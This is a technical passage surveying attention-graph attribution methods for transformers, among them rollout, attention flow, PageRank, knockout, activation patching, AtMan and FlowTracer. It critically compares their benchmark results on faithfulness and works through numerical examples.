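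The two measures can also give opposite results for the same ranking. The Grads baseline ranks tokens using the gradients of the attention weights. On SST-2, masking its top-ranked tokens lowers the probability by 0.354 and masking its bottom-ranked tokens lowers it by 0.234, so by this measure the ranking is roughly right. The log-odds scores are −0.313 and −0.776 respectively, so by that measure the bottom-ranked tokens mattered more.

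The tables also lack a random ranking, so a reader can compare the methods with each other but can't tell how far rollout's 0.322 is above chance. This matters because once 80 or 90 percent of a review is masked, almost any ranking will have removed something the model needed.

### A second algorithm on the same edges

*PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) keeps the three kinds of edge weight but replaces maximum flow with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. PageRank gives higher scores to nodes that would be visited more often by a walker who chooses edges in proportion to their weights. In this version, the walker can move up or down a layer, and with probability 0.15 jumps to another node instead of following an edge.

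With plain attention weights, PageRank has an AOPC of 0.372 on SST-2, almost the same as attention flow. Multiplying the weights by their gradients raises the AOPC to 0.412. The table below compares the three ways of combining layers.

| Calculation | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, attention weights | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Flow, attention weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
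| PageRank, attention weights | 0.372 | 0.361 | 0.394 | 0.387 | 0.381 |
| Flow, weights times gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| PageRank, weights times gradients | 0.412 | 0.380 | 0.437 | 0.443 | 0.402 |

Gradients help both algorithms on every dataset, which is the most consistent finding in the two papers, but the size of the gain varies. On IMDB, gradients add 0.185 to flow and only 0.019 to PageRank, although both algorithms use the same edges. AGF's large lead on IMDB therefore depends on something about the flow calculation or the experiment, and the result needs to be repeated independently before anyone relies on it.

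*PR-XAI* doesn't provide that repetition. Its thirteen baselines have the same scores as in the 2025 benchmark, and its main tables leave out the 2025 flow methods. It claims that gradient-weighted PageRank outperforms the best existing methods, but AGF scored higher on SST-2 and IMDB. On the other three datasets, PageRank beat AGF by between 0.004 and 0.008.

Azarkhalili and colleagues also placed neutral sentences before and after 5,000 film reviews and checked what share of each method's top-ranked tokens came from the review. The model's classification scores stayed above 92 percent, so the padding did little to harm its performance. With 100 to 200 tokens added on each side, 71 percent of the top tenth of tokens ranked by gradient-weighted PageRank came from the review, compared with 68 percent for AttCAT, 67 percent for KernelShap and 61 percent for raw attention.

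This test has an advantage over masking because the experimenters know in advance that the added text is irrelevant to the sentiment. But irrelevant tokens can still affect a model's output. If the padding changed the output slightly, a faithful method should assign it some importance, and the test would count this as an error.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

You and colleagues tested rollout on BERT-base against leave-one-out, using ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation. They hid one token at a time using the attention mask and recorded the change in the logit. They also removed tokens cumulatively, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up. The gap between the two results measures how well a ranking separates important from unimportant tokens, but it isn't on the same scale as the AOPC values above.

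| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Rollout's correlation was 0.71 in the verb-number experiment but is 0.08 here. The tasks, models and types of correlation all differ, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. The lower figure is consistent with the weak correlations Abnar and Zuidema found for sentiment. One noun usually determines the answer in a verb-number sentence, whereas a review can express its sentiment in several places.

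Leave-one-out handles such repetition badly. Suppose a review calls a film "awful" and later "dreadful", and either word alone is enough for the model to assign a 95 percent probability to a negative label. Removing one word changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, even though removing both might lower the probability to 30 percent. A method that ranked the two words first would do well in a cumulative test, but its ranking would differ from that of leave-one-out.

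The table is consistent with this explanation. On IMDB, whose reviews are long, both LRP methods separate important from unimportant tokens about twice as well as leave-one-out. You et al. suggest that correlated features in longer texts may also explain why CP-LRP's advantage in correlation almost disappears on this dataset. Low agreement with leave-one-out is therefore weak evidence against a method when several tokens repeat the same information.

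On SST, the two tests also rank the LRP variants differently. CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP has the slightly larger gap. CP-LRP's better agreement is surprising because hiding a token forces softmax to redistribute its attention, yet CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed and only AttnLRP tries to account for how they arise. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation largely to its softmax rule, which approximates a large change by a straight line. When they held the attention weights fixed in only some layers, the correlation improved most in the middle and later layers.

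Both variants may also leave out positional encoding, the part of the input that gives each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore it.

Integrated gradients comes last in every column, although it did well in the two other benchmarks. Studies can calculate it differently. The ALTI study used mask tokens as the baseline and 100 steps, and its results still depended on how it reduced each token's vector to one number. With the same gradients, comprehensiveness on IMDB was 0.214 using vector lengths and 0.179 using averages. A different baseline or reduction could explain much of the disagreement between studies, but only a direct comparison could confirm this.

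Good mathematical properties don't guarantee accurate importance scores either. You and colleagues built two equivalent attention models without softmax to test AttnLRP. Integrated gradients gave identical scores on both, as its theory requires, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, the reference for importance here.

### What takes the place of a missing token

Removing tokens creates texts unlike those the model was trained on, such as a review in which every other word is a mask token. The probability may drop because evidence is missing or because the input is unusual, and the tests above measure the combined effect.

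Comparing methods solves part of the problem, because the test removes the same number of tokens for every ranking at each cut-off. But a method that ranks verbs and conjunctions highly may still score better than one that favours adjectives because removing verbs and conjunctions leaves the text more broken. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* cites work by Zaman and Belinkov, who found that removal tests favour attribution methods that work by removing tokens.

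The paper justifies its choice of tests by citing a study by Chan and colleagues, in which comprehensiveness and sufficiency distinguished faithful explanations from random ones better than other common measures. This is a useful minimum standard, but ranking two good explanations is harder than distinguishing a good one from a random one, and most of the differences in the AOPC tables are small. Some researchers retrain the model on texts with missing tokens so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it, but the retrained model may rely on different tokens from the original.

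An experiment on images shows how much the replacement can matter. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tested heat maps for classifiers of semiconductor wafer maps, small pictures that show which chips on a wafer passed or failed. It removed pixels in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A lower area is better, because confidence should fall quickly when the most important pixels are removed first.

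Rollout on a small vision transformer had an area of 0.211. Grad-CAM, which weights a network's late feature maps by gradients, had areas of 0.432 to 0.525 on three other networks. These tests replaced the missing pixels with zeros. When the researchers blurred the pixels instead, the order of the networks reversed. Black is the background in these pictures, so zeros may make part of the wafer seem to vanish, while blurring leaves it smudged. Neither zeros nor blurring is obviously the right way to represent missing information.

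The study applied rollout and gradients to different networks, so even with zeros, the result doesn't show on its own that rollout is the better method. To separate the method from the network, the researchers also tried RISE, which covers random parts of an image and measures how the confidence changes. With RISE, all four networks had areas of about 0.1. The earlier gap therefore seems to come from the explanation methods, and RISE beat both. But RISE itself covers pixels, so a test that deletes pixels is likely to favour it, for the reason Zaman and Belinkov give for text.

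Differences in resolution could also explain part of the gap. The vision transformer divides each picture into 256 patches, and rollout scores each one. In Swin, one of the networks tested with Grad-CAM, the final feature map for these pictures has only four cells. A heat map with four cells is too coarse to pick out a thin scratch, even if it accurately reflects what the network computed.

### Gradients as a reference and as a rival

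Abnar and Zuidema treated agreement with gradients as evidence for a method, and Modarressi and colleagues did the same for GlobEnc. But gradients can miss a feature that matters, and a method that matched them perfectly would be no better than they are. GlobEnc agreed closely with gradient-based scores, yet in the ALTI comparison it had lower comprehensiveness on SST-2 than gradient length did. ALTI scored higher than both, which it could do only by ranking tokens differently from the gradients.

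Bastings and Filippova argued for purpose-built attribution methods in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, and later comparisons with raw attention and plain rollout mostly support their case. Gradient length beat rollout on comprehensiveness in all four BERT comparisons in the ALTI study, and integrated gradients beat rollout on four of five datasets in the attention flow benchmark. The exception is the study by You and colleagues, in which rollout did better than integrated gradients but far worse than either form of LRP.

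The argument is weaker against the newer graphs. ALTI uses no gradients, but in its comparison it beat every gradient method on comprehensiveness, and no gradient method beat it on sufficiency. AGF and gradient-weighted PageRank use both the graph and gradients, and scored higher on most datasets than plain attention or gradients alone. These methods were also designed for input attribution, so the choice is no longer between attention and purpose-built methods.

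Gradients and LRP can show evidence for and against a chosen class, an advantage these scores don't measure. For someone asking why a model predicted one label rather than another, that may matter more than a few hundredths of AOPC. It is also unclear how the strongest methods rank, since none of these studies compares ALTI, AGF and AttnLRP on the same test with the same model.

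## How can a path be tested by cutting it?

An attention graph describes the path a token's content takes to the prediction. To test that path, researchers leave the token in the text and block the connection between two positions at chosen layers. Deleting the token would show whether the prediction depends on it, but not which path its content took.

In the verb-number model, for example, the attention maps suggest that content from "key" reaches CLS through the position of the missing verb. Deleting "key" would harm the prediction whichever route its content took. Blocking the verb's position from attending to "key" in layer 1 would test this route specifically.

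### Attention knockout

The standard way to block a connection is attention knockout:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability of its answer.
2. Choose a receiving position, a source position and a set of layers.
3. In every head of those layers, set the attention score between the two positions to minus infinity before softmax.
4. Run the model again and see how much the probability of the same answer has changed.

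Softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of exactly 0 and rescales the other weights so that they still sum to 1. If a head's output is $o$, and the blocked source had weight $A_c$ and value $v_c$, the output changes by

$$\Delta o = \frac{A_c}{1-A_c}\,(o - v_c).$$

The effect therefore depends on how much the source's value differs from the head's output, not on how much the source contributed. This is why removing the first token from the earlier two-token head raised its output from 0.5 to 5. Value Zeroing avoids this problem by keeping the weights fixed.

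Studies often report the relative change in the answer's probability, as *Map the Flow* (2025) does for models that answer questions about videos. A fall from 0.80 to 0.32 is a change of −60 percent. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) divides the change in log probability by the size of the original log probability, and warns that the same absolute change then looks larger in a more confident model. For example, a drop of 0.1 in log probability is a 100 percent change from −0.1 but a 5 percent change from −2.

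### How facts reach the last token

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used knockout to study how decoders complete factual statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", whose answer is "Apple". They tested a 48-layer GPT-2 on 1,209 queries and the 28-layer GPT-J on 1,199, using only queries that the model answered correctly. They blocked the last position from attending either to the subject ("Beats Music") or to the remaining words, which express the relation. Each cut covered nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or five in GPT-J, and they repeated it from the bottom of the network to the top.

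Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation first and the subject later. In GPT-2, the prediction usually survived if the last subject token was the only one left visible, but lost 50 to 100 percent of its probability if that token was blocked.

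The subject's hidden state contains more than the input words by the time the last position attends to it. Geva and colleagues measured what share of the words it most strongly encoded were related to the subject. Cancelling the early feed-forward updates at the subject's position reduced this share by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30 percent. An attention graph can show the edge from "Music" to the last position, but not that feed-forward sublayers added much of the information that edge carries.

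*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) found a similar drop when it blocked the subject in Mamba models, which use a running state instead of ordinary attention. Models seem to vary more in how they build up the subject's hidden state. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) switched off whole sublayers and found that in Qwen-based models, early attention contributed more at the last subject token than the feed-forward sublayers did.

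### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal state instead of blocking a connection. The researcher runs the model on a base text and a donor text, then reruns the base text with one state copied from the donor run. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) measures how far the patch moves the output towards the donor's. If a logit is 2 in the base run, 6 in the donor run and 5 after patching, the patch recovers three quarters of the difference.

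In that study, patching the outputs of both attention layers recovered no more than patching only the layer with sparse attention. So the layer with diffuse attention added nothing to this distinction, although rollout would count its weights in full. Recovery was below 1, so the residual connection must have carried some of the information.

Geva and colleagues contrast knockout, which shows where information travels, with causal tracing, which shows where it is located. Causal tracing is a form of patching that damages the input and then restores individual hidden states.

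Patching results also depend on the choice of donor text. Ferrando and Voita examined this with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which a model should complete with a number above 32. An earlier patching study had used a contrast text whose first year ended in 01. By Ferrando and Voita's edge scores, the heads for comparing numbers were important in both texts and became less important only when the year ended in 00. This makes sense because a model still has to avoid "00" after "01". They conclude that patching is fragile, but the problem here is that the contrast text still requires the ability under study.

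### Indirect routes

If token A's content can reach the readout directly or through another position B, a single cut can be misleading.

| Route that A's content takes | Cut A to readout | Cut A to B | Cut both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | Output changes | No change | Output changes |
| Through B only | No change | Output changes | Output changes |
| Both, and either is enough | No change | No change | Output changes |

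The table assumes that the cuts have no side effects. Cutting the connection from B to the readout wouldn't answer the question, because it also removes whatever else B contributes.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes such a case in models that answer questions about images. Its knockout stops the answer position from attending to the question in every layer. But the punctuation and instructions between the question and the answer can still attend to the question, and the answer position can attend to them. The paper also reports results from blocking these relay tokens, but only as supporting evidence because they were less clean.

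*Back to the Question* (2026) compares two cuts to study how irrelevant images mislead a model. One blocks the irrelevant images only from the text that follows, and the other blocks them from every group of tokens. If the results differ, information from the images may be taking an indirect route through tokens outside that text.

A cut can strengthen an indirect route. In the simplified three-token model from the discussion of gradients, the readout's sensitivity to token 1 is 0.96, of which 0.72 comes through hidden state 1 and 0.24 through hidden state 2. Stopping the readout from attending to position 1 leaves a sensitivity of 0.40 rather than 0.24, because softmax shifts some of hidden state 1's attention weight to hidden state 2.

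Content can also move between two positions before the first cut layer. Geva and colleagues block the path in several neighbouring layers to reduce this. In GPT-2, blocking the relation words in just one layer had no significant effect. Blocking more layers at once had larger effects but also disrupted more of the model's normal processing.

Cutting one edge also does not isolate one path. With 58 tokens in BERT-base, a single first-layer edge lies on about $4.3 \times 10^{17}$ of the paths to a given readout, so knocking out that edge tests them all together.

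### Redundancy and compensation

Two positions can also supply the same content. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on the values 1, 1 and 0 produce an output of 1. Blocking either of the first two positions leaves the output at 1, because its weight moves to the other. Blocking both moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

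Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They compare it to two soldiers shooting a prisoner. Stopping only one of them would not save the prisoner, but that doesn't make them both innocent. Gradients also miss the two positions' contributions, because the earlier formula gives a gradient of 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0 with respect to either attention score. Rollout does better here because it gives both positions credit.

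Self-repair appeared in every input tested, averaging 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. The search covered only the most important 1 percent of attention weights, and the count depends on the thresholds for treating weights as near zero and effects as near equal.

Blocking several positions together reveals this redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 58 source positions, one receiving position already has 1,653 pairs to test. Edin and colleagues instead flatten the softmax when they compute gradients, which approximates the effect of changing several scores at once. They note that it isn't always right to measure a joint effect, since a real change to the input might affect only one of the scores.

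Compensation can happen outside the attention head too. Edin and colleagues cite earlier work on backup heads, which take over when another head is disabled, and on normalisation, which enlarges the remaining contributions when one disappears. In both cases, a connection the model normally uses can seem unimportant when it is cut.

### Unnatural states and control cuts

A knockout can also make an unused connection look important, because it puts the model in a state that may not have occurred in training. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position often lowered the answer's probability substantially, whichever token was there. When they left that position visible, blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 40 percent instead of 60. Blocking the relation words in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J lowered it by less than 5 percent instead of about 20. The relation and the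 subject still arrived in the same order.

Geva and colleagues attribute this to a positional bias, and attention sinks are a likely mechanism. If a sink receives 80 percent of a head's weight and has a value close to zero, blocking it multiplies every other contribution by five. The prediction may then fail because the head's output is too large, even though the sink added almost nothing to that output.

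Control cuts help separate the effect of losing a particular connection from that of general disruption. For comparison, *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks other kinds of edges in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) studies heads that link cultural identities to associated items. It compares blocking the edge between an item and its associated identity with blocking the edge to an unrelated identity, and with making the original cut in random heads. Ideally, the control edge should have a similar attention weight to the edge being tested because, by the formula above, blocking a larger weight redistributes more attention.

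### Do the graph's scores predict what a cut does?

Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that analyse a model's internal workings, included Information Flow Routes, which scores edges without intervening. A circuit is the part of a model responsible for some behaviour. The benchmark ranks a model's connections by each method's scores, keeps the top fraction $k$, and replaces what travels along the rest with activations from a contrasting input. Faithfulness here is the share of the model's task performance that the remaining circuit $C_k$ preserves. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the overall score as

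$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 \text{Faithfulness}(C_k)\,dk.$$

It can exceed 1 because a circuit without the connections that oppose the answer may do better than the whole model. Edin and colleagues report these averages over 11 combinations of model and task.

| Method | Average CPR |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.40 |
| Edge attribution patching, a gradient estimate of patching | 0.93 |
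| The same, with integrated gradients on the inputs | 1.56 |
| Edin and colleagues' method | 2.13 |

Information Flow Routes did worse than the random ranking in three of the 11 combinations. On a task where GPT-2 must identify the recipient in a sentence, the method scored 0.58, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients. Ferrando and Voita had found many of the known heads on this task, so finding known heads doesn't guarantee that the routes preserve the model's performance.

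The benchmark's connections link heads and feed-forward sublayers rather than token positions, so it doesn't directly test an attention graph. Information Flow Routes also has no negative scores, so it can't identify connections that oppose the answer, and CPR rewards methods that can. Still, Information Flow Routes beats a random ranking by only a small margin, which is poor evidence that its scores identify the connections a prediction depends on.

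*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked attention heads in biological models using a database of known regulatory links between genes. Disabling the top-ranked heads did not affect predictions of how cells respond when a gene is altered, but disabling randomly chosen heads did. A head's match to known biology was therefore a poor guide to whether it mattered for this task.

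In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied whole sentences in 20 mathematics solutions written by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. They also generated 100 continuations with the sentence and 100 without it to see how the later text changed.

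The effects of blocking attention to a sentence and of resampling it had a rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Attention from heads that focus on a few sentences had a correlation of 0.22 with the effects of resampling. We can't conclude much about attention in particular from this weak correlation, because the two interventions are also only weakly correlated with each other. They also measure different things. If a plan led the model to calculate a number, blocking attention to the plan leaves that number in the text, while resampling the plan can change it.

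### AtMan

*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023) weakens attention to a token in every layer and head instead of cutting one connection. It multiplies the token's attention scores by 0.1 before softmax and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. When the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the answer is "fries", weakening attention to "burgers" has the largest effect.

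Multiplying a token's attention scores by 0.1 gives a rough test of the token's importance, but it doesn't show the route its information takes. The test is rough because, above the first layer, the token's position also holds content from other tokens. Multiplying by 0.1 can also raise a token's weight instead of lowering it, because it brings a negative score closer to zero. If two tokens have scores of 2.2 and 0, multiplying the first score by 0.1 lowers that token's weight from 0.90 to about 0.55. If the first score is −2.2, the weight rises from 0.10 to about 0.45. Deiseroth and colleagues tried subtracting a constant from the scores instead, which always lowers the weight. This worked slightly better when they weakened tokens one at a time, but not with the version they chose.

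When that version weakens a token, it also weakens others with similar input vectors, because their information may be redundant. Several patches of an image may show the same panda, so weakening only one might change little. Similar input vectors don't guarantee that the model uses the tokens in the same way. In tests on images, though, weakening similar tokens together gave better maps than weakening one at a time, while blocking tokens completely gave worse maps.

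Deiseroth and colleagues used GPT-J to compare AtMan with other methods on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers appear in a given passage. They defined average precision as the share of a method's total score that falls on the labelled answer.

| Method | Average precision on SQuAD |
|---|---|
| Attention rollout, adapted | 23.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 |
| Gradient times input | 51.7 |
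| Chefer and colleagues | 72.7 |
| AtMan | 73.7 |

The adapted rollout adds the answer to the end of the prompt and combines the attention from the answer's positions. It did better than a map that scored every passage token equally, which would get only about 2 because the passages averaged 153 tokens and the labelled answers 3.4. AtMan did far better than rollout, and also led on recall, by 93.4 to 53.4. The adapted rollout still ignores the model's output probabilities, whereas AtMan measures them directly.

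AtMan leads the gradient method of Chefer and colleagues by only one point, so its advantage over rollout doesn't show that intervening is better than using gradients. AtMan needs only slightly more memory than an ordinary run, but it runs the model once for every token tested. On images, it took about ten times as long as the gradient method.

The SQuAD labels also mark where a person would find the answer, not which tokens GPT-J used. If the model recalled a fact from training instead of reading it in the passage, a faithful map could score badly. AtMan's score of 73.7, against 23.1 for rollout, therefore shows that AtMan matches the labels much better, but matching the labels is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

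## What changes when the model generates text?

In a decoder, the causal mask gives early tokens more routes to the readout than late ones, so an attention graph can assign them more weight even if every position spreads its attention evenly. Each generated token also becomes an input for the next one, so tracing information back to the input tokens may lead to text the model generated rather than to the prompt.

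### Why early tokens score higher

Suppose a decoder has three tokens and two layers, and every position divides its attention equally among the positions it can see. Position 1 gives all its weight to itself, position 2 gives a half to each of positions 1 and 2, and position 3 gives a third to each of the three. Although the attention is evenly divided, multiplying the two layers' attention matrices gives tokens 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 for the readout at position 3. Earlier tokens score higher because they can reach the readout through more hidden states, with three for token 1, two for token 2 and one for token 3.

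The usual residual adjustment favours the readout's own token, but this effect fades with depth.

| Calculation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, no residual | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 2 layers, with residual | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 6 layers, with residual | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 12 layers, with residual | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Position 1 keeps any weight it receives, so with enough layers token 1 gets nearly all of the score. An attention sink at that position speeds this up, as in the earlier 12-layer example, but the bias toward token 1 exists without one. Contraction makes the score rows similar, and in a decoder the mask also determines which token scores highest in them.

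When Abnar and Zuidema introduced rollout and flow, they warned that both methods, which they had designed for encoders, would favour the initial tokens in a decoder. They recommended first normalising for each position's receptive field, the set of positions it can attend to, but gave no formula.

Whether the effect is an error depends on how the scores are used. The extra routes exist in the model as well as in the graph. If heads spread their attention evenly and passed content on unchanged, and there were no residual connections, token 1 would make up 61 percent of the readout's hidden state. A normalised score instead measures whether a token contributes more than its position alone would predict.

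### A flow network for decoders

Metzger and colleagues adapted attention flow to decoders. In their network, each position has edges only to itself and later positions, and the flow ends at the position just before the token being predicted. For encoder-decoder models, they connect the encoder's final hidden states to every layer of the decoder.

They also set a condition for fair normalisation, which they call positional independence. If every edge has the same capacity $c$, every token should have a normalised flow of $c$, whatever its position in the text.

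It is easy to work out what this requires. Suppose the token is at position $m$ and the model is predicting position $n$, so the readout is at position $n-1$. With two or more layers, the token's flow can pass through any of the $n-m$ positions from $m$ to $n-1$, and each has one edge of capacity $c$ into the readout. The maximum flow is $c(n-m)$, so the right divisor is $n-m$. But the paper prints this one, where $O$ is the number of output tokens:

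$$1 + (O - (n-m)) - m = 1 + O - n$$

The $m$ cancels, so the divisor is the same for every token that contributes to a prediction and can't change the tokens' ranking. For three tokens and a prediction at position 4, the flows are $3c$, $2c$ and $c$. With $O = 4$, the printed divisor is 1, so the flows don't change. The formula is probably a misprint, but code that followed it would keep the bias.

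Dividing by $n-m$ does work in the example with uniform attention. Without the residual adjustment, the flows are (1, 0.67, 0.33), and dividing them by 3, 2 and 1 gives 0.33 for every token. With the adjustment, the flows (0.5, 0.33, 0.67) become (0.17, 0.17, 0.67), so only the readout's own token still has a larger value than the others.

### When generated tokens become inputs

In one of the mathematics problems discussed below, Julie is reading a 120-page book. She read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today, and wants to read half of the remaining pages tomorrow. The model writes that she read 24 pages today and 36 in total, that 84 remain, and that the answer is 42. When it writes "42", it can attend directly to the "84" it has just written. An ordinary attention graph treats "84" as an input token and may attribute most of the prediction to it. Someone who wants to know which parts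 of the question mattered also has to trace "84" back to the question.

When a model generates text, earlier positions affect later ones in two ways. Later positions can attend to the hidden states of earlier ones, and the token the model chooses at one position becomes the input at the next. A complete graph would need an edge for this second link, from the top layer at one position to the input at the next, but no attention weight corresponds to that edge.

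Most methods for generated text avoid the problem by merging the layers. Their graphs have one node per token and an edge from each token to every later one, so paths go from earlier tokens to later ones instead of from layer to layer.

However, merging the layers discards their order. Suppose the position of "84" attends to "120" only in layer 20, and the readout for "42" attends to "84" only in layer 10. Content that reaches "84" in layer 20 arrives too late to be picked up in layer 10, but the merged graph still has a path from "120" through "84" to the answer. The content might still influence the answer by affecting which token the model writes after "84", but the attention weights don't show whether it did.

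### FlowTracer

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a merged graph to decide which generated tokens should get more weight in training. Its method, FlowTracer, averages the attention weights over all heads in the middle third of the layers. For each pair of tokens, this gives $W_{ik}$, the average attention weight that token $k$ gives to an earlier token $i$.

Many paths in this graph never reach the answer. FlowTracer therefore computes, for each token, how much of its influence does:

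$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}$$

The calculation starts from the answer, where $h = 1$, and works backwards. The new weights $W'$ favour edges towards tokens that lead to the answer. By definition, the sum of $W_{ik}h(k)$ over $k$ is $h(i)$, so the new weights leaving each token sum to 1 and no flow is lost.

FlowTracer then sends one unit of flow forward, divided equally among the question tokens:

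$$f(k) = \sum_{i<k} f(i)\,W'_{ik}$$

A token's throughput is its inflow plus its outflow. For tokens between the question and the answer, the two are equal, so throughput is twice $f(k)$. Like rollout, the method multiplies the edge weights along each path and adds up the products. It doesn't compute a maximum flow, although Dong and colleagues call the edge weights capacities.

Suppose "24" gives 0.9 of its attention to "12" and 0.1 to "Julie", and the answer gives 0.8 to "24" and 0.2 to "12". We can ignore attention between the question tokens.

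| Edge | Attention weight | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| "12" to "24" | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| "12" to the answer | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| "Julie" to "24" | 0.1 | 1 |
| "24" to the answer | 0.8 | 1 |

Only 8 percent of the answer's attention traces back to "Julie". But each question token starts with half of the flow, and all of the flow from "Julie" passes through "24", its only route to the answer. "Julie" therefore supplies 0.5 of the 0.89 that passes through "24". The reweighting removes tokens with no route to the answer but scales up weak routes, so FlowTracer's scores are better suited to finding generated tokens that carry a lot of flow than to ranking the words of the question.

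### Masking high-flow tokens

To test whether high-flow tokens matter, Dong and colleagues sampled 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and had the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B answer them. They cut each answer at a random point and masked 20 percent of the tokens before the cut, so later tokens could no longer attend to them. The model then wrote the rest of the answer again.

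| Tokens masked | Final answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The results follow the order FlowTracer predicts. The right-hand column is more informative because each problem has only one correct answer, so an answer that changed without a change in correctness was wrong both times. About two thirds of the changes after high-flow masking, and 85 percent after random masking, were from one wrong answer to another.

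The high-flow tokens were mostly punctuation, line breaks, mathematical operators and repeated variable names, while the low-flow tokens were mostly ordinary nouns and verbs. Dong and colleagues conclude that the high-flow tokens collect information from the preceding text and pass it on. For example, a full stop might hold a summary of its sentence.

However, punctuation marks are also common attention sinks. FlowTracer uses attention weights and ignores the length of the value vectors, so it would still give a high score to a line break that receives much attention but supplies almost no content. This is less of a problem for a sink at the start of the prompt, which starts with the same share of flow as every other question token and has no earlier tokens to receive more from. A sink in the generated text can receive flow from earlier tokens, so its score isn't limited in this way.

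The masking results fit either explanation. As in knockout experiments, blocking a sink can disrupt a head even if the sink supplied nothing. In the book problem, masking high-flow tokens led the model to write that 120 pages were left and to give 120 as the answer, which looks like the loss of an intermediate result. In another example, about a man who cycles to work, the model wrote nonsense about him working "6 hours and 2 minutes", which looks more like general disruption.

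Dong and colleagues report no control for attention sinks. One control would set the value vectors of the same tokens to zero and leave the attention weights unchanged. If answers changed as often as before, the tokens' content must have mattered. Another would mask low-flow tokens that together receive as much attention as the high-flow ones. Even then, the experiment would test the importance of tokens, not of individual routes, because masking a token blocks every path through it.

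### Using flow in training

FlowTracer is mainly meant for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. Dong and colleagues start from GRPO, a standard method in which the model writes several answers to each question and every token of an answer gets the same credit or blame. FlowTracer multiplies that credit or blame by 1.5 for the 40 percent of tokens with the highest flow. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, for answers of up to about 1,000 or 8,000 tokens. The middle column shows results for a simpler rule that picks the tokens with the highest attention scores.

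| Model and answer length | GRPO | Highest attention | FlowTracer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 1,000 | 37.1 | 38.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8,000 | 44.8 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,000 | 39.4 | 41.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 | 50.3 | 50.9 | 52.5 |

FlowTracer does best in every row, but the simpler attention rule achieves between a quarter and two thirds of its gain without following any paths. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 52.6 percent with GRPO to 60.4 with the attention rule and 63.2 with FlowTracer. The tables don't report the spread over repeated training runs, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference between the two rules is noise.

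The ranking contains useful information, since emphasising the lowest-flow 40 percent of tokens instead lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 39.4 to 37.8. The exact flow values are much less useful. When Dong and colleagues scaled each token's signal by its flow, the smaller model's average fell to 28.7, below the 37.1 it reached with plain GRPO.

Most of the gain comes from punctuation and other delimiters. With the smaller model, emphasising only high-flow delimiters gave an average of 38.8, compared with 37.6 for only high-flow content words. Dong and colleagues don't report results for emphasising delimiters regardless of their flow. If that worked equally well, the graph would add little beyond a list of delimiters.

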